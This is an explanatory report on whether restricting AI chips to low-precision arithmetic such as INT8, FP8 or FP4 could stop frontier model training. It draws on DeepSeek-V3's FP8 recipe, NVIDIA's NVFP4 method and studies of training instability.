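# Limiting AI chips to low-precision arithmetic as a barrier to frontier training

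## Number formats, the training step and the idea of an inference-only chip

A precision limit is a rule or chip design that restricts an AI chip to computing in short number formats, such as 8-bit integers (INT8) or 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP8 and FP4). It is meant to let chips run finished AI models, which is called inference or serving, while preventing frontier training, which is training a model with about as much computation as the largest current runs. Whether it can work depends on whether a chip restricted to these formats could still train a frontier model.

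The same chips are now used both to train AI models and to run them. Governments that agreed to stop frontier training would still want to use the models they have, and some proposals for international agreements would let them do so on inference-only chips, which could run models but would be useless or very inefficient for training. If low-precision arithmetic turns out to be enough for training, an agreement that relied on chips limited to it would still allow frontier training.

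### Range and spacing

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold the exponent, and the rest, the mantissa, hold the digits. With m mantissa bits, an ordinary number has the value

(−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where S, E and M are the contents of the three fields and the bias is a fixed offset that makes negative exponents possible. The exponent bits set the range of the format. The mantissa bits set the spacing between neighbouring values, and that spacing grows with the numbers: in the FP8 variant E4M3 (4 exponent bits, 3 mantissa bits) the steps between 1 and 2 are an eighth, while above 256 they are 32. Engineers call each doubling, from 1 to 2 or from 256 to 512, a binade.

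INT8 has no exponent. It holds the whole numbers from −128 to 127, and software multiplies them by a scale factor to cover the range the data need.

| Format | Bits (sign, exponent, mantissa) | Largest value | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 (1, 8, 23) | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.00000012 |
| BF16 | 16 (1, 8, 7) | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.0078 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 (1, 4, 3) | 448 | 0.125 |
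| FP8 E5M2 | 8 (1, 5, 2) | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP4 E2M1 | 4 (1, 2, 1) | 6 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | 8 (no exponent) | 127 | 1 |

The INT8 row treats the format as plain integers. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023), an industry standard for short formats, multiplies each integer by 1/64, so its INT8 values go up to 1 63/64 in steps of 1/64.

BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 bits cut off. It keeps FP32's range but loses most of its digits, which suits neural networks. The older 16-bit format, FP16, uses more bits for digits and fewer for range, so small gradients round to zero during training unless engineers first multiply them by a constant. In *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019) trained image, speech, translation and recommendation networks in BF16 and matched FP32's results in the same number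 of steps, without that scaling or any retuning.

An 8-bit format has fewer bits to divide between range and precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposes two variants because some networks needed both. It recommends E4M3 for weights and activations (the numbers that flow through a network) and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients (the values used to adjust the weights during training). E4M3 has so little range that it omits the codes for infinity to raise its maximum from 240 to 448.

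A scale factor shifts the range of magnitudes a format can represent without widening the ratio between the largest and smallest nonzero magnitudes, so that ratio is what matters. It is 12 in FP4, 127 in INT8, about 229,000 in E4M3 and nearly 3.8 billion in E5M2.

### Block scaling

The simplest way to use a short format is to pick one scale for a whole tensor, the table of numbers that holds a layer's weights or activations. A single outlier then sets the scale for millions of other values, so many of them round to zero. Block scaling gives each small group of neighbouring numbers its own scale.

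FP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To store the values 0.30, −0.07, 0.012 and 0.001 in this format, we can divide them by a shared scale of 0.05, which makes the largest value 6. The results are 6, −1.4, 0.24 and 0.02, which round to 6, −1.5, 0 and 0. Multiplying by the scale returns 0.30 unchanged, but −0.07 becomes −0.075, an error of 7%, and the two smallest values become 0.

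If the two smallest values had their own block, with a scale of 0.002, they would be stored as 6 and 0.5 and recovered exactly. Using more bits per element also reduces the error. With one scale for all four values, INT8 loses only the 0.001, and E4M3 represents all four to within about half a percent.

The two FP4 formats in current hardware differ in how they choose the scale. MXFP4 groups 32 values under a scale that must be a power of two, so the scale cannot be 0.05. The specification's conversion rule picks 1/16 instead, and 0.30 becomes 4.8, rounds to 4 and returns as 0.25. NVIDIA's NVFP4 groups 16 values under a scale in E4M3, which has fractional steps. The nearest such scale to 0.05 is about 0.0508, and 0.30 returns as 0.305. A further FP32 scale for the whole tensor keeps the block scales within range. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that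 a power-of-two scale hurts FP4 more than FP8 because it can leave up to one binade of the element format unused, and E4M3 has 18 binades while FP4 has fewer than four.

The shared scales add little storage. *MXCode* (2026) calculates the storage per value as the element's bits plus the scale's bits divided by the block size, which comes to 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits for NVFP4. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model trained largely in FP8, used larger blocks, with one scale for every 128 activations and one for every 128-by-128 tile of weights.

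Block scaling complicates a rule that identifies number formats by their bit length. The arithmetic inside a block is 4-bit or 8-bit, but the block scales span a far wider range than the elements do. A table of block-scaled FP4 numbers can therefore hold both very large and very small values, provided they are in different blocks.

### One training step

Most of a language model's arithmetic takes place in linear layers, each of which multiplies a table of inputs, X, by a table of weights, W. X has one row for each token (a word or piece of a word). One training step runs as follows.

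1. In the forward pass the layer computes its outputs, Y = XW, and hands them to the next layer. At the end of the network the software compares the model's prediction with the correct token and computes the loss, a single number for the size of the error.
2. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse. Each layer receives G, the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, and computes GWᵀ, the gradient with respect to its inputs (the activation gradient). The layer before it needs this result to continue.
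3. The layer also computes XᵀG, the gradient with respect to its own weights.
4. An optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into changes, combines the weight gradient with a running memory of earlier ones and subtracts a small multiple of the result from W.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) calls the three matrix multiplications Fprop (XW), Dgrad (GWᵀ) and Wgrad (XᵀG). Inference uses only Fprop. If X has N rows and K columns and W has K rows and M columns, each of the three takes N × K × M multiplications, so training does three times as much matrix multiplication as inference on the same tokens.

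Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad are all matrix multiplications, so a chip with fast matrix multipliers for Fprop can run the other two as well. The instruction to multiply two matrices is the same in training and inference. A precision limit therefore works only if G, or the weight update, needs digits or range that the short format lacks.

There are reasons to expect such a difference. Gradients tend to be small and spread over many orders of magnitude, which is why Micikevicius and colleagues assigned them the variant with more range. The weight update is even harder to do in low precision, because it adds a tiny change to a much larger weight. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in BF16 and each step should raise it by 0.001. The next value above 1.0 is about 1.0078, so the sum rounds back to 1.0. After a thousand such steps the weight is still 1.0, whereas in FP32 it would have reached 2.0.

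The usual remedy is mixed-precision training, which uses short number formats for the large matrix multiplications and longer ones for some other steps. In Kalamkar and colleagues' procedure, each matrix multiplication takes BF16 inputs and sums the products in an FP32 register called an accumulator. The optimizer updates an FP32 copy of the weights, called the master weights, and the software then makes a new BF16 copy for the next forward pass. In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the same arrangement with block-scaled formats of 8 bits or fewer. They converted both inputs to every matrix multiplication to the short format and ran normalization and similar element-by-element steps in BF16 or FP32.

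In training, block scaling can also round the same weight to two different values within a single step. The blocks have to run along the direction in which a multiplication sums its products. Fprop uses W and Dgrad uses its transpose, so the blocks run along rows in one case and columns in the other. Inference doesn't have this problem because it never uses the transpose.

### The origin of the inference-only chip

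The belief that low-precision numbers are good enough for inference but not for training is older than today's AI industry. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes an early case. In 1995, researchers began to use 25 workstations with a custom chip, the T0, for both training and inference in speech recognition. They found 16 bits too few for training, but could still train on the chip by using two 16-bit words for each number, which doubled the training time. They made up the lost time by processing examples in batches, so that the machine updated its weights less often.

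Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Jouppi and colleagues describe in the same paper, is the best-known chip built only for inference. Google started the project in 2013, after projecting that it would have to double its data centres if each user did three minutes of voice search a day. The chip entered service in 2015, 15 months after design began. For training, Google bought ordinary graphics processors (GPUs). The TPU had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit integers, which fed their products into 32-bit accumulators. It could also multiply 16-bit integers, at a quarter of the speed.

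Google chose integers for the first TPU to save energy and chip area. An 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point one, and the TPU ran inference on Google's own workloads 15 to 30 times faster than the processors of its day. Jouppi and colleagues noted in 2017 that virtually all training at the time used floating point, and that 8-bit integers were usually good enough for inference. They did not test whether 8-bit training could work, and Google did not design the chip as a barrier to training.

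Google moved to floating point when it wanted a chip for training as well as inference. The TPUv2, in service from 2017, multiplied BF16 numbers and summed them in FP32. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides about that chip and its successor, lists five challenges of training. One is the need for wider operands, described as "more than int8". The others are more computation, more memory (the backward pass reuses data from the forward pass), more programmability, and the difficulty of making many chips work on one model. The slides do not rank the five, but the list makes it unlikely that the number format alone explains the gap between an inference chip and a training chip of that period.

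Research in those years gave the belief some support for 8-bit arithmetic but less for 16-bit. In 2019, Kalamkar and colleagues cited numerous studies in which 16 bits were enough for training, including work with 16-bit integers that matched FP32 on image networks. Below 16 bits, they found methods that worked on small tests but lost accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs.

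The belief that integers suffice for inference also needed qualifying. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Patterson, 2021) lists as one of Google's lessons that some inference tasks require floating point. Google's 2020 inference chip, the TPUv4i, had the same floating-point formats as its training chip, the TPUv4, according to TechInsights' *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details*. The main difference was that the TPUv4i had one processing core instead of two, so that air could cool it.

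How much accuracy a model loses when served in INT8 depends on how its numbers are scaled. Micikevicius and colleagues converted a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters from 16-bit numbers to INT8, using one scale for each tensor of activations. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.51 to 10.29, but was 8.41 in E4M3. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues used a separate scale for every 32 integers, and the perplexity of Meta's LLaMA-7B barely changed, from 9.49 in FP32 to 9.50. The two results are not a controlled comparison, because the models and test texts differ, but they fit the account of outliers given above.

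Integer arithmetic is also more efficient in hardware. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimates that multiply-and-add circuits for FP8 are 50% to 180% less efficient than those for INT8, depending on the accumulator, and recommends integers for phones and other small devices. An INT8-only inference chip is therefore a sensible commercial product, whether or not it is useful for arms control.

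FP8 fits the old division between training and inference much less well, since its designers meant it for both. Micikevicius and colleagues saw an advantage in not having to convert a model trained in FP8 before serving it. Their training experiments only simulated FP8, by rounding numbers to 8 bits and then multiplying them in 16 bits. They also worked for NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, which had chips to sell. Other chip designers still adopted the format. The *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)*, by Micikevicius, Oberman and colleagues (2023), also has authors from AMD, Google and Meta, including Norm Jouppi, first author of the paper on the integer-only TPU.

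Hardware has since added lower-precision formats with each generation. NVIDIA's matrix units gained BF16 with the A100, FP8 with the H100, and FP6 and FP4 with the B100, the first of the Blackwell generation, according to the survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). AMD's MI350X also multiplies MXFP4 natively, as *CertiSum* (2026) notes. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) lists Blackwell's block-scaled FP8 at twice the rate of BF16 and its FP4 at four times. A developer who can train in those formats can speed up the matrix multiplications by up to the same factor, and NVIDIA has already trained a 12-billion-parameter model with most of its matrix multiplications in NVFP4.

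## Pretraining in FP8 at large scale

A precision limit at FP8 would allow 8-bit matrix multiplication and forbid higher-precision formats. It could prevent frontier training only if very large runs need 16-bit multiplication. Developers have been training large models at least partly in FP8 since 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reported which steps of its training ran in FP8 and which did not.

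### Early work

Researchers trained networks in 8-bit floating point before common AI chips supported it. *To FP8 and Back Again* (Lee, Bae and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to papers from 2018 and 2019, which also proposed ways to keep training stable, such as stochastic rounding and adding up products in small chunks. NVIDIA's GPUs did not support these techniques, and running them in software took as much time as the 8-bit format saved.

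Two papers on formats followed in 2022. In one, Micikevicius and colleagues proposed E4M3 and E5M2. DeepSeek later cited the other, *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks* by Noune and colleagues, as an inspiration.

At first, training in these formats used one scale for each whole tensor. In the procedure that *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) describes, software multiplies the activations A by a factor s_A that brings the largest of them to the format's maximum, and scales the weights W the same way by a factor s_W. The chip multiplies the two rounded tensors, and dividing the result by s_A × s_W gives approximately AW.

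*Inflection-2* (2023), from the American start-up Inflection AI, describes an early large FP8 run. The company trained a language model on 5,000 H100 GPUs in "fp8 mixed precision", using about 10^25 floating-point operations, which is in the same class of training compute as Google's PaLM 2 Large.

The announcement includes no loss curve or comparison with BF16, and it does not specify which steps ran in FP8. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence of how much of training can run in 8 bits.

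### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and so uses only 37 billion of those parameters. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs in less than two months. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU hours, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total cost would be $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and test runs.

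The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips and slower FP64 (64-bit) arithmetic. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, NVIDIA made both cuts to comply with regulations. The cut to FP64 would not have hindered training, since deep learning uses no format more precise than FP32.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 billion operations per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, this comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, a little over a third of the figure for Inflection-2. They also estimate that Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, needs almost ten times as much computation per token. DeepSeek-V3 was therefore a large run, but not one of the largest that developers could afford at the time.

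DeepSeek ran all three matrix multiplications of a linear layer (Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad) in FP8. It used a separate scale for each group of 128 neighbouring activations within a token and for each 128-by-128 tile of weights, instead of one scale per tensor. A token typically enters a layer as 7,168 numbers, so it has 56 scales, and an expert's 7,168-by-2,048 weight matrix has 896. DeepSeek computed each scale from the values being converted, whereas some earlier methods estimated it from the maxima of previous steps.

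These small groups allowed DeepSeek to use E4M3 for every input to an FP8 multiplication, including gradients, for which earlier methods had used E5M2. Only the spread of values within a group has to fit the format, so DeepSeek could use for precision the bit that E5M2 uses for range.

The backward pass needs the activations in different groups because Wgrad sums over tokens, not channels (the positions within a token's list of numbers). The software has to convert the stored activations back from FP8, transpose them and round them again in groups that cover one channel of 128 tokens. DeepSeek tried to avoid this kind of regrouping for activation gradients by giving them 128-by-128 tiles, like the weights, since a square tile holds the same numbers when transposed. In a test run of about 300 billion tokens, a model with 16 billion parameters diverged with this grouping, meaning its loss rose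 and training failed, even though the 8-bit format was the same. DeepSeek's explanation is that gradients differ greatly from token to token, so a tile that spans 128 tokens makes very large values share a scale with very small ones.

The following table lists the formats that DeepSeek used in the different parts of the computation.

| Part of the computation | Format |
|---|---|
| Inputs to Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad | FP8 (E4M3) |
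| Outputs of those multiplications | BF16 or FP32 |
| Attention, normalization, embedding, output head, and the gates that choose experts | BF16 or FP32 |
| Activations kept for the backward pass in linear layers | FP8, but a custom 12-bit format (E5M6) for those that come out of attention |
| Activations on their way to the experts | FP8 |
| Results on their way back from the experts | BF16 |

DeepSeek kept some operations in higher-precision formats because they are sensitive to rounding, and others because they use so little compute that converting them to FP8 would save little. It also kept the master weights and optimizer state in 16 or 32 bits.

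### The accumulator problem

An FP8 number in the E4M3 format has four significant bits, three stored and one implied, so the product of two such numbers fits exactly into eight. Lemieux and Overton give this as the reason matrix hardware takes short inputs but holds the sum in a wider format. The sum needs the width because a single output value can be the total of several thousand products of very different sizes.

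NVIDIA's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H800, don't keep enough bits when they sum FP8 products. Their tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, take 32 products at a time, shift them to line up with the largest, keep 13 bits after the leading bit and cut off the rest. Zhao and colleagues describe the register that holds the running total as FP22, with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 13 mantissa bits, compared with 23 mantissa bits in FP32.

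For example, suppose the running total has reached 1,024 and each further batch of 32 products should add 0.3. With 13 mantissa bits, the values just above 1,024 are 0.125 apart. The register cannot hold 1,024.3, so it drops the low-order bits and stores 1,024.25. The next batch brings the total to 1,024.55, which is cut to 1,024.5. Each batch adds 0.25 instead of 0.3, so after 100 batches the total is 1,049 instead of 1,054. The errors accumulate because dropping bits from a positive total can only make it smaller.

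DeepSeek tested narrow accumulation by multiplying two random matrices, with each output the sum of 4,096 products, and found a maximum relative error of nearly 2%. The error is worse in larger models because they sum more products. Some FP8 software nevertheless used narrow accumulation by default.

DeepSeek addresses this by emptying the narrow register before its total grows large. After every 128 products, the software copies the partial sum to FP32 registers on the chip's general-purpose arithmetic units (which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores), where it is added to a running total. In the example, four batches give a partial sum of 1.2. The narrow register holds this almost exactly because its steps near 1 are about 0.0001. FP32 has steps of the same size just above 1,024, so after 25 transfers the total is within 0.01 of 1,054.

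The interval of 128 matches the size of the scaling groups. One output value y is

y = Σ_g a_g × b_g × (Σ_k x_k × w_k)

where g runs over the groups, k runs over the 128 positions in a group, x and w are the FP8 numbers, and a_g and b_g are the scales that restore the activations and weights to their true size. The tensor cores compute the inner sum. The CUDA cores multiply it by the two scales and add it to the outer sum in FP32, so the same transfer solves both problems.

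DeepSeek found 128 to be the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without slowing the chip much. The slowdown is limited because one group of threads can use the tensor cores while another moves its partial sums. The engineers still considered the method a compromise and asked chip designers for wider accumulators and for tensor cores that apply the scales in hardware. Zhao and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips apply block scales this way.

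Earlier researchers had proposed adding up products in chunks but found it too slow in software. DeepSeek made a version of it fast enough on an unmodified commercial chip.

### How FP8 compared with BF16

DeepSeek tested the method by training two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion parameters and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion tokens. The loss in FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16. DeepSeek considers this difference well within the random variation between training runs.

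The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 was not compared with a BF16 version, so nobody knows how good it would have been in BF16. Zhao and colleagues explain that full-scale comparisons cost too much, so they tested each technique on small models, made a few adjustments at larger scale and then combined everything in a single run.

The tests were also much shorter than the real run. The 230-billion-parameter model was trained on about a sixteenth as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3, and some problems with FP8 appear only late in training. The full run provides some evidence about this later stage. DeepSeek reports that over 14.8 trillion tokens it had no unrecoverable loss spikes and never had to roll back to an earlier checkpoint. In DeepSeek's own benchmark tests, the finished model was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of 2024.

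DeepSeek-V3's full training run is good evidence that FP8 training can stay stable at this scale and produce a strong model. The close match to BF16 was found only in the two smaller models, so a penalty of a few percent in DeepSeek-V3's training efficiency could have gone unnoticed. A penalty large enough to be a barrier to frontier training would have been noticed.

### The case against FP8

Lee and colleagues at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud argue that the FP8 methods available before DeepSeek-V3 were too unstable to save money. Their concern is "not whether LLM pretraining with FP8 is possible but whether it is profitable". A run that diverges wastes all the computing since its last checkpoint, and a method that works only with carefully chosen settings requires extra test runs to find them. Either problem can cancel the gain from faster arithmetic.

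They first tested MS-AMP, a software package for FP8 training released in 2023, on real H100s. A Llama-style model with 120 million parameters learned as fast in FP8 as in BF16 on a carefully filtered collection of educational web pages. But when they trained a GPT-2 model of about the same size on a different collection of web text, its FP8 loss stayed above the BF16 loss even after six times as many training steps. The gap widened when they also converted the output layer to FP8. They suspect that FP8 may work less well with unfiltered data, but the models also differed, so the two tests cannot establish this.

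In a second set of experiments, Lee and colleagues started from BF16, which has seven mantissa bits, and removed those bits one at a time. Llama models with 7 billion parameters diverged within 5,000 steps with three or four left. With five, the model trained normally, but a measure of how sharply the loss reacts to small changes in the model's output more than tripled between step 1,000 and step 5,000, while it barely changed in BF16. The researchers take the rise as an early sign of trouble that the loss curve does not yet show.

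E4M3 also has three mantissa bits, and DeepSeek's much larger models trained well with it. The results probably differ because the simulation was harsher than real FP8 training. It cut off the surplus bits, which pulls every number towards zero, whereas a chip would round to the nearest value. It also cut bits from the results of each multiplication, which DeepSeek kept in BF16 or FP32. Lee and colleagues call the simulation an imperfect approximation.

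Training in BF16 can also be unstable. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 with its default settings and different random starting points, 18 of 188 runs in BF16 diverged. None of the 70 runs in TF32, a 19-bit format with three more mantissa bits than BF16, diverged. Developers accept some instability in BF16 because it's so much faster than longer formats, and they could make the same choice about FP8.

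Lee and colleagues see DeepSeek-V3 as support for their view, arguing that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own matrix-multiplication programs, with groups of 128 and FP32 sums, if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough. This is a reasonable reading of FP8 training before December 2024. It is a much weaker argument about FP8 training since then, because DeepSeek has open-sourced those programs. Lee and colleagues do not claim that FP8 training is impractical, but they ask that new methods face tougher tests than the standard ones.

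Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Fishman and colleagues (2024), in which a Llama model with 7 billion parameters began to diverge in FP8 only after 200 billion tokens, so short tests would have missed the problem. Fishman and colleagues traced it to very large activations in one type of layer and reduced it with additional scale factors. Since Lee and colleagues studied only the early part of training, they think their own results probably understate the instability.

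### FP8 pretraining since 2025

Zhao and colleagues write that no open-source large model had been trained in FP8 before DeepSeek-V3. Several developers have since reported doing so. According to *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-H models in FP8 with one scale per tensor, and Meta used FP8 for Llama 4. Both kept a few transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up the model, in higher precision. FP8 training can therefore work without fine-grained scaling.

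Smaller developers also pretrain in FP8. The translation company DeepL has described pretraining its language models in FP8 on a cluster of 544 H100s and serving them in the same format. *MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of models for phones and other small devices, describes a more cautious design. The developers used FP8 for Fprop and Dgrad but kept Wgrad in BF16 because they considered the parameters extremely sensitive to precision. The three multiplications are the same size, so two thirds of the arithmetic in those layers ran in FP8.

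One published attempt at FP8 pretraining failed. The developers of the Swiss open model Apertus switched to FP8 late in the pretraining of their 8-billion-parameter version, after about 8 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports that throughput rose by 26%, from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second on each GPU, but the loss immediately rose by about 0.01. Training then ran smoothly for 300 billion tokens before the loss increased substantially. The developers rolled back to before the switch and finished the run without FP8.

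The Apertus method used one scale per tensor for all linear layers, without DeepSeek's small groups or the high-precision blocks of Nemotron-H and Llama 4. The developers had also chosen the model's design before they tried FP8. In later work, some of them changed the order of the normalization steps, which greatly reduced outliers in the activations. This design made FP8 training more stable and let them run attention in FP8 too, which DeepSeek had not done.

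Research on FP8 methods has continued alongside these production runs. *MOSS* (2025) trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, 34% faster than in BF16, with nearly identical loss curves and similar scores on later tests. The BF16 comparison apparently covers only 5,000 steps, though the FP8 run continued to 35,000. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) continued pretraining two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 160 billion tokens. Like DeepSeek, it used E4M3 in both the forward and backward pass.

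The software has also become easier to obtain. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library manages FP8 on Hopper chips and block-scaled FP8 (MXFP8) on Blackwell. NVIDIA says an 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP8 closely matched BF16 in perplexity. The company has an interest in such claims because it sells the chips, but users can check them. The Apertus team, for example, used the same library and reported that its attempt failed.

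We cannot infer from these cases what share of large training runs use FP8, because developers of closed models, who carry out many of the largest runs, seldom publish the number formats they train in. But by 2025 FP8 was an ordinary engineering option, with more than one working method and some known failure modes.

### A limit set at FP8

A rule that limited the tensor cores to FP8 and left the rest of the chip alone would probably not prevent frontier training. DeepSeek would have had to change its run somewhat, because it kept the matrix multiplications in attention, the output head and the expert gates in BF16 or FP32. Developers under such a rule could convert these steps to FP8, as some of the Apertus team later did for attention, or move them to the CUDA cores, which on the H100 multiply BF16 matrices at about a seventh of the tensor cores' speed, according to figures that Lee and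 colleagues cite. Developers who can use either BF16 or FP8 often choose FP8 because it is faster, so the rule would mostly take away the slower format. Runs like that of Apertus would lose a fallback, but developers who knew about the rule could design their models for FP8 from the start.

Lee and colleagues ask whether FP8 is cheaper than BF16, given the instability they describe. That instability matters less here, because a developer who had only FP8 chips could not choose BF16 and would ask whether it could train the model at an acceptable price. Some restarts and extra test runs would make frontier training more expensive, but a well-funded company or government could pay for them.

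The evidence leaves room for a stricter rule. In every run whose developers have published the details, some operations used 16 or 32 bits, and DeepSeek's remedy for Hopper's narrow accumulators depends on FP32 addition. None of these runs shows that a chip with no arithmetic wider than 8 bits could train a large model. A limit could therefore target the remaining high-precision operations instead of the multipliers. Narrowing the accumulators alone would not be enough, because DeepSeek got around Hopper's narrow ones by using other units on the same chip.

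The other way to tighten the rule is to ban FP8 and allow only FP4. That would also stop companies such as DeepL from using FP8 to serve their models, and it would work only if training needs 8 bits.

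## Pretraining in FP4

A precision limit at FP4 could prevent frontier training only if training needs more than 4 bits. Most of the evidence comes from NVIDIA, which has pretrained three large language models with most of their matrix multiplications in its NVFP4 format. The largest, from June 2026, has 550 billion parameters. In each run, NVIDIA kept at least 15% of the network in formats with more bits, because its test models diverged when every linear layer used FP4.

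### Why FP4 is harder than FP8

FP4 can represent eight magnitudes, counting zero, while E4M3 can represent 127. A scaled value of 5 rounds to 4 or 6 in FP4, an error of 20%. Rounding errors in E4M3 stay below about 6%, except for numbers near the bottom of its range.

Outliers also cause more rounding error in FP4 than in E4M3. When software scales an FP4 block so that its largest value becomes 6, any value less than 1/24 as large rounds to zero. In E4M3, a value rounds to zero only if it is about 459,000 times smaller than the largest.

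Coarse rounding also worsens the transposition problem, where the same weight takes two different values within one training step. Suppose a weight of 0.07 shares a block with a largest value of 0.6 in the forward pass. The scale is 0.1, so the weight becomes 0.7, rounds to 0.5 and is scaled back to 0.05. In the backward pass, the blocks run along the matrix's other dimension, and the largest value in the weight's new block might be 0.3. The scale is then 0.05, so the weight becomes 1.4, rounds to 1.5 and is scaled back to 0.075. The backward pass therefore computes gradients for a slightly different network from the one used in the forward pass. Rahimifar, Darabi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization*, consider this mismatch a fundamental source of instability in FP4 training.

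### NVIDIA's recipe

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a training method built around NVFP4's block and tensor scales. If t is the largest magnitude in the tensor and b the largest in a block, the software stores the block's scale as

448 × b / t, rounded to E4M3

and multiplies it by t / 2,688 to recover the true scale, b / 6. (The number 2,688 is 6 × 448, the product of the largest FP4 and E4M3 values.)

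In a tensor whose largest value is 30, a block with a largest value of 0.3 needs a stored scale of 4.48, which rounds to 4.5. The true scale is 0.0502, close to the ideal 0.05. The block that contains the 30 gets a stored scale of 448, so no block can overflow. A block of very small values can still be lost. If its largest value is 0.00003, it needs a stored scale of about 0.00045, which E4M3 rounds to zero.

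For weights, NVIDIA replaces the strips of 16 values with 16-by-16 tiles, which still group the same values after transposing. The weight in the earlier example would round to 0.05 in both passes, but the scaling is coarser. NVIDIA keeps the strips for activations and gradients because smaller groups round more accurately and training is less sensitive to a mismatch in activations than in weights.

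The recipe deals with outliers by applying random Hadamard transforms to the inputs of Wgrad (the multiplication that produces the weight gradient) before rounding them. A Hadamard transform mixes a group of numbers by adding and subtracting them in different combinations, so that one large number contributes to all the results. For a group of four numbers, it computes four sums with different signs and halves each one. The numbers 29, 7, 11 and 1 become:

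- (29 + 7 + 11 + 1) / 2 = 24
- (29 − 7 + 11 − 1) / 2 = 16
- (29 + 7 − 11 − 1) / 2 = 12
- (29 − 7 − 11 + 1) / 2 = 6

If we round the original numbers directly to FP4 with a scale of 29/6, we get back 29, 7.25, 9.67 and 0. The transformed numbers divided by 4 are 6, 4, 3 and 1.5, which FP4 represents exactly. Multiplying these by 4 and applying the same transform again gives back the original 29, 7, 11 and 1. Most groups don't fit FP4 this neatly, but the example shows how the transform can preserve a small number next to an outlier.

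Training doesn't need a separate step to undo the transform. The transform is a matrix H that satisfies HHᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. If the software replaces the inputs A and B with AH and HᵀB, then (AH)(HᵀB) = AB, so the product is the same apart from rounding errors.

A Hadamard transform can also create an outlier, as when it turns 5, 5, 5 and 5 into 10, 0, 0 and 0. NVIDIA therefore first flips the signs of the numbers in randomly chosen positions. If the second number changes sign, the transform turns 5, −5, 5 and 5 into 5, 5, −5 and 5, which has no outlier.

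Larger transforms spread an outlier across more numbers, so a single large number shrinks to half its size in a group of four, a quarter in a group of 16 and about an eleventh in a group of 128. NVIDIA chose groups of 16 as a compromise between accuracy and the amount of extra arithmetic. It transforms only the inputs of Wgrad because the other two multiplications use the weights. Transforming the weights in a different direction for each pass would bring back the mismatch that the square tiles remove.

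The recipe also rounds gradients stochastically, so that their rounding errors do not build up in one direction, and keeps the most sensitive linear layers in BF16. In a 62-block model, NVIDIA kept the linear layers of the first two and last eight blocks in BF16, or 16% of all linear layers. Attention, the embedding and the output head did not use 4-bit precision either.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

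NVIDIA tested which layers to keep in BF16 on a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The model diverged early when every linear layer used plain NVFP4, and techniques such as stochastic rounding on their own only delayed the divergence. It trained normally when the last four of its 20 blocks stayed in BF16, but not when the first four did. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* attributes this to the final layers needing more range and precision than FP4 provides.

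NVIDIA started from a checkpoint of a 12-billion-parameter model at 3.43 trillion tokens and removed one part of the recipe at a time. The loss got worse without stochastic rounding, Hadamard transforms or square tiles. Keeping fewer layers in BF16 also made the loss worse, but training stayed stable with only the last four blocks in BF16, so NVIDIA could probably have used FP4 for more of the model.

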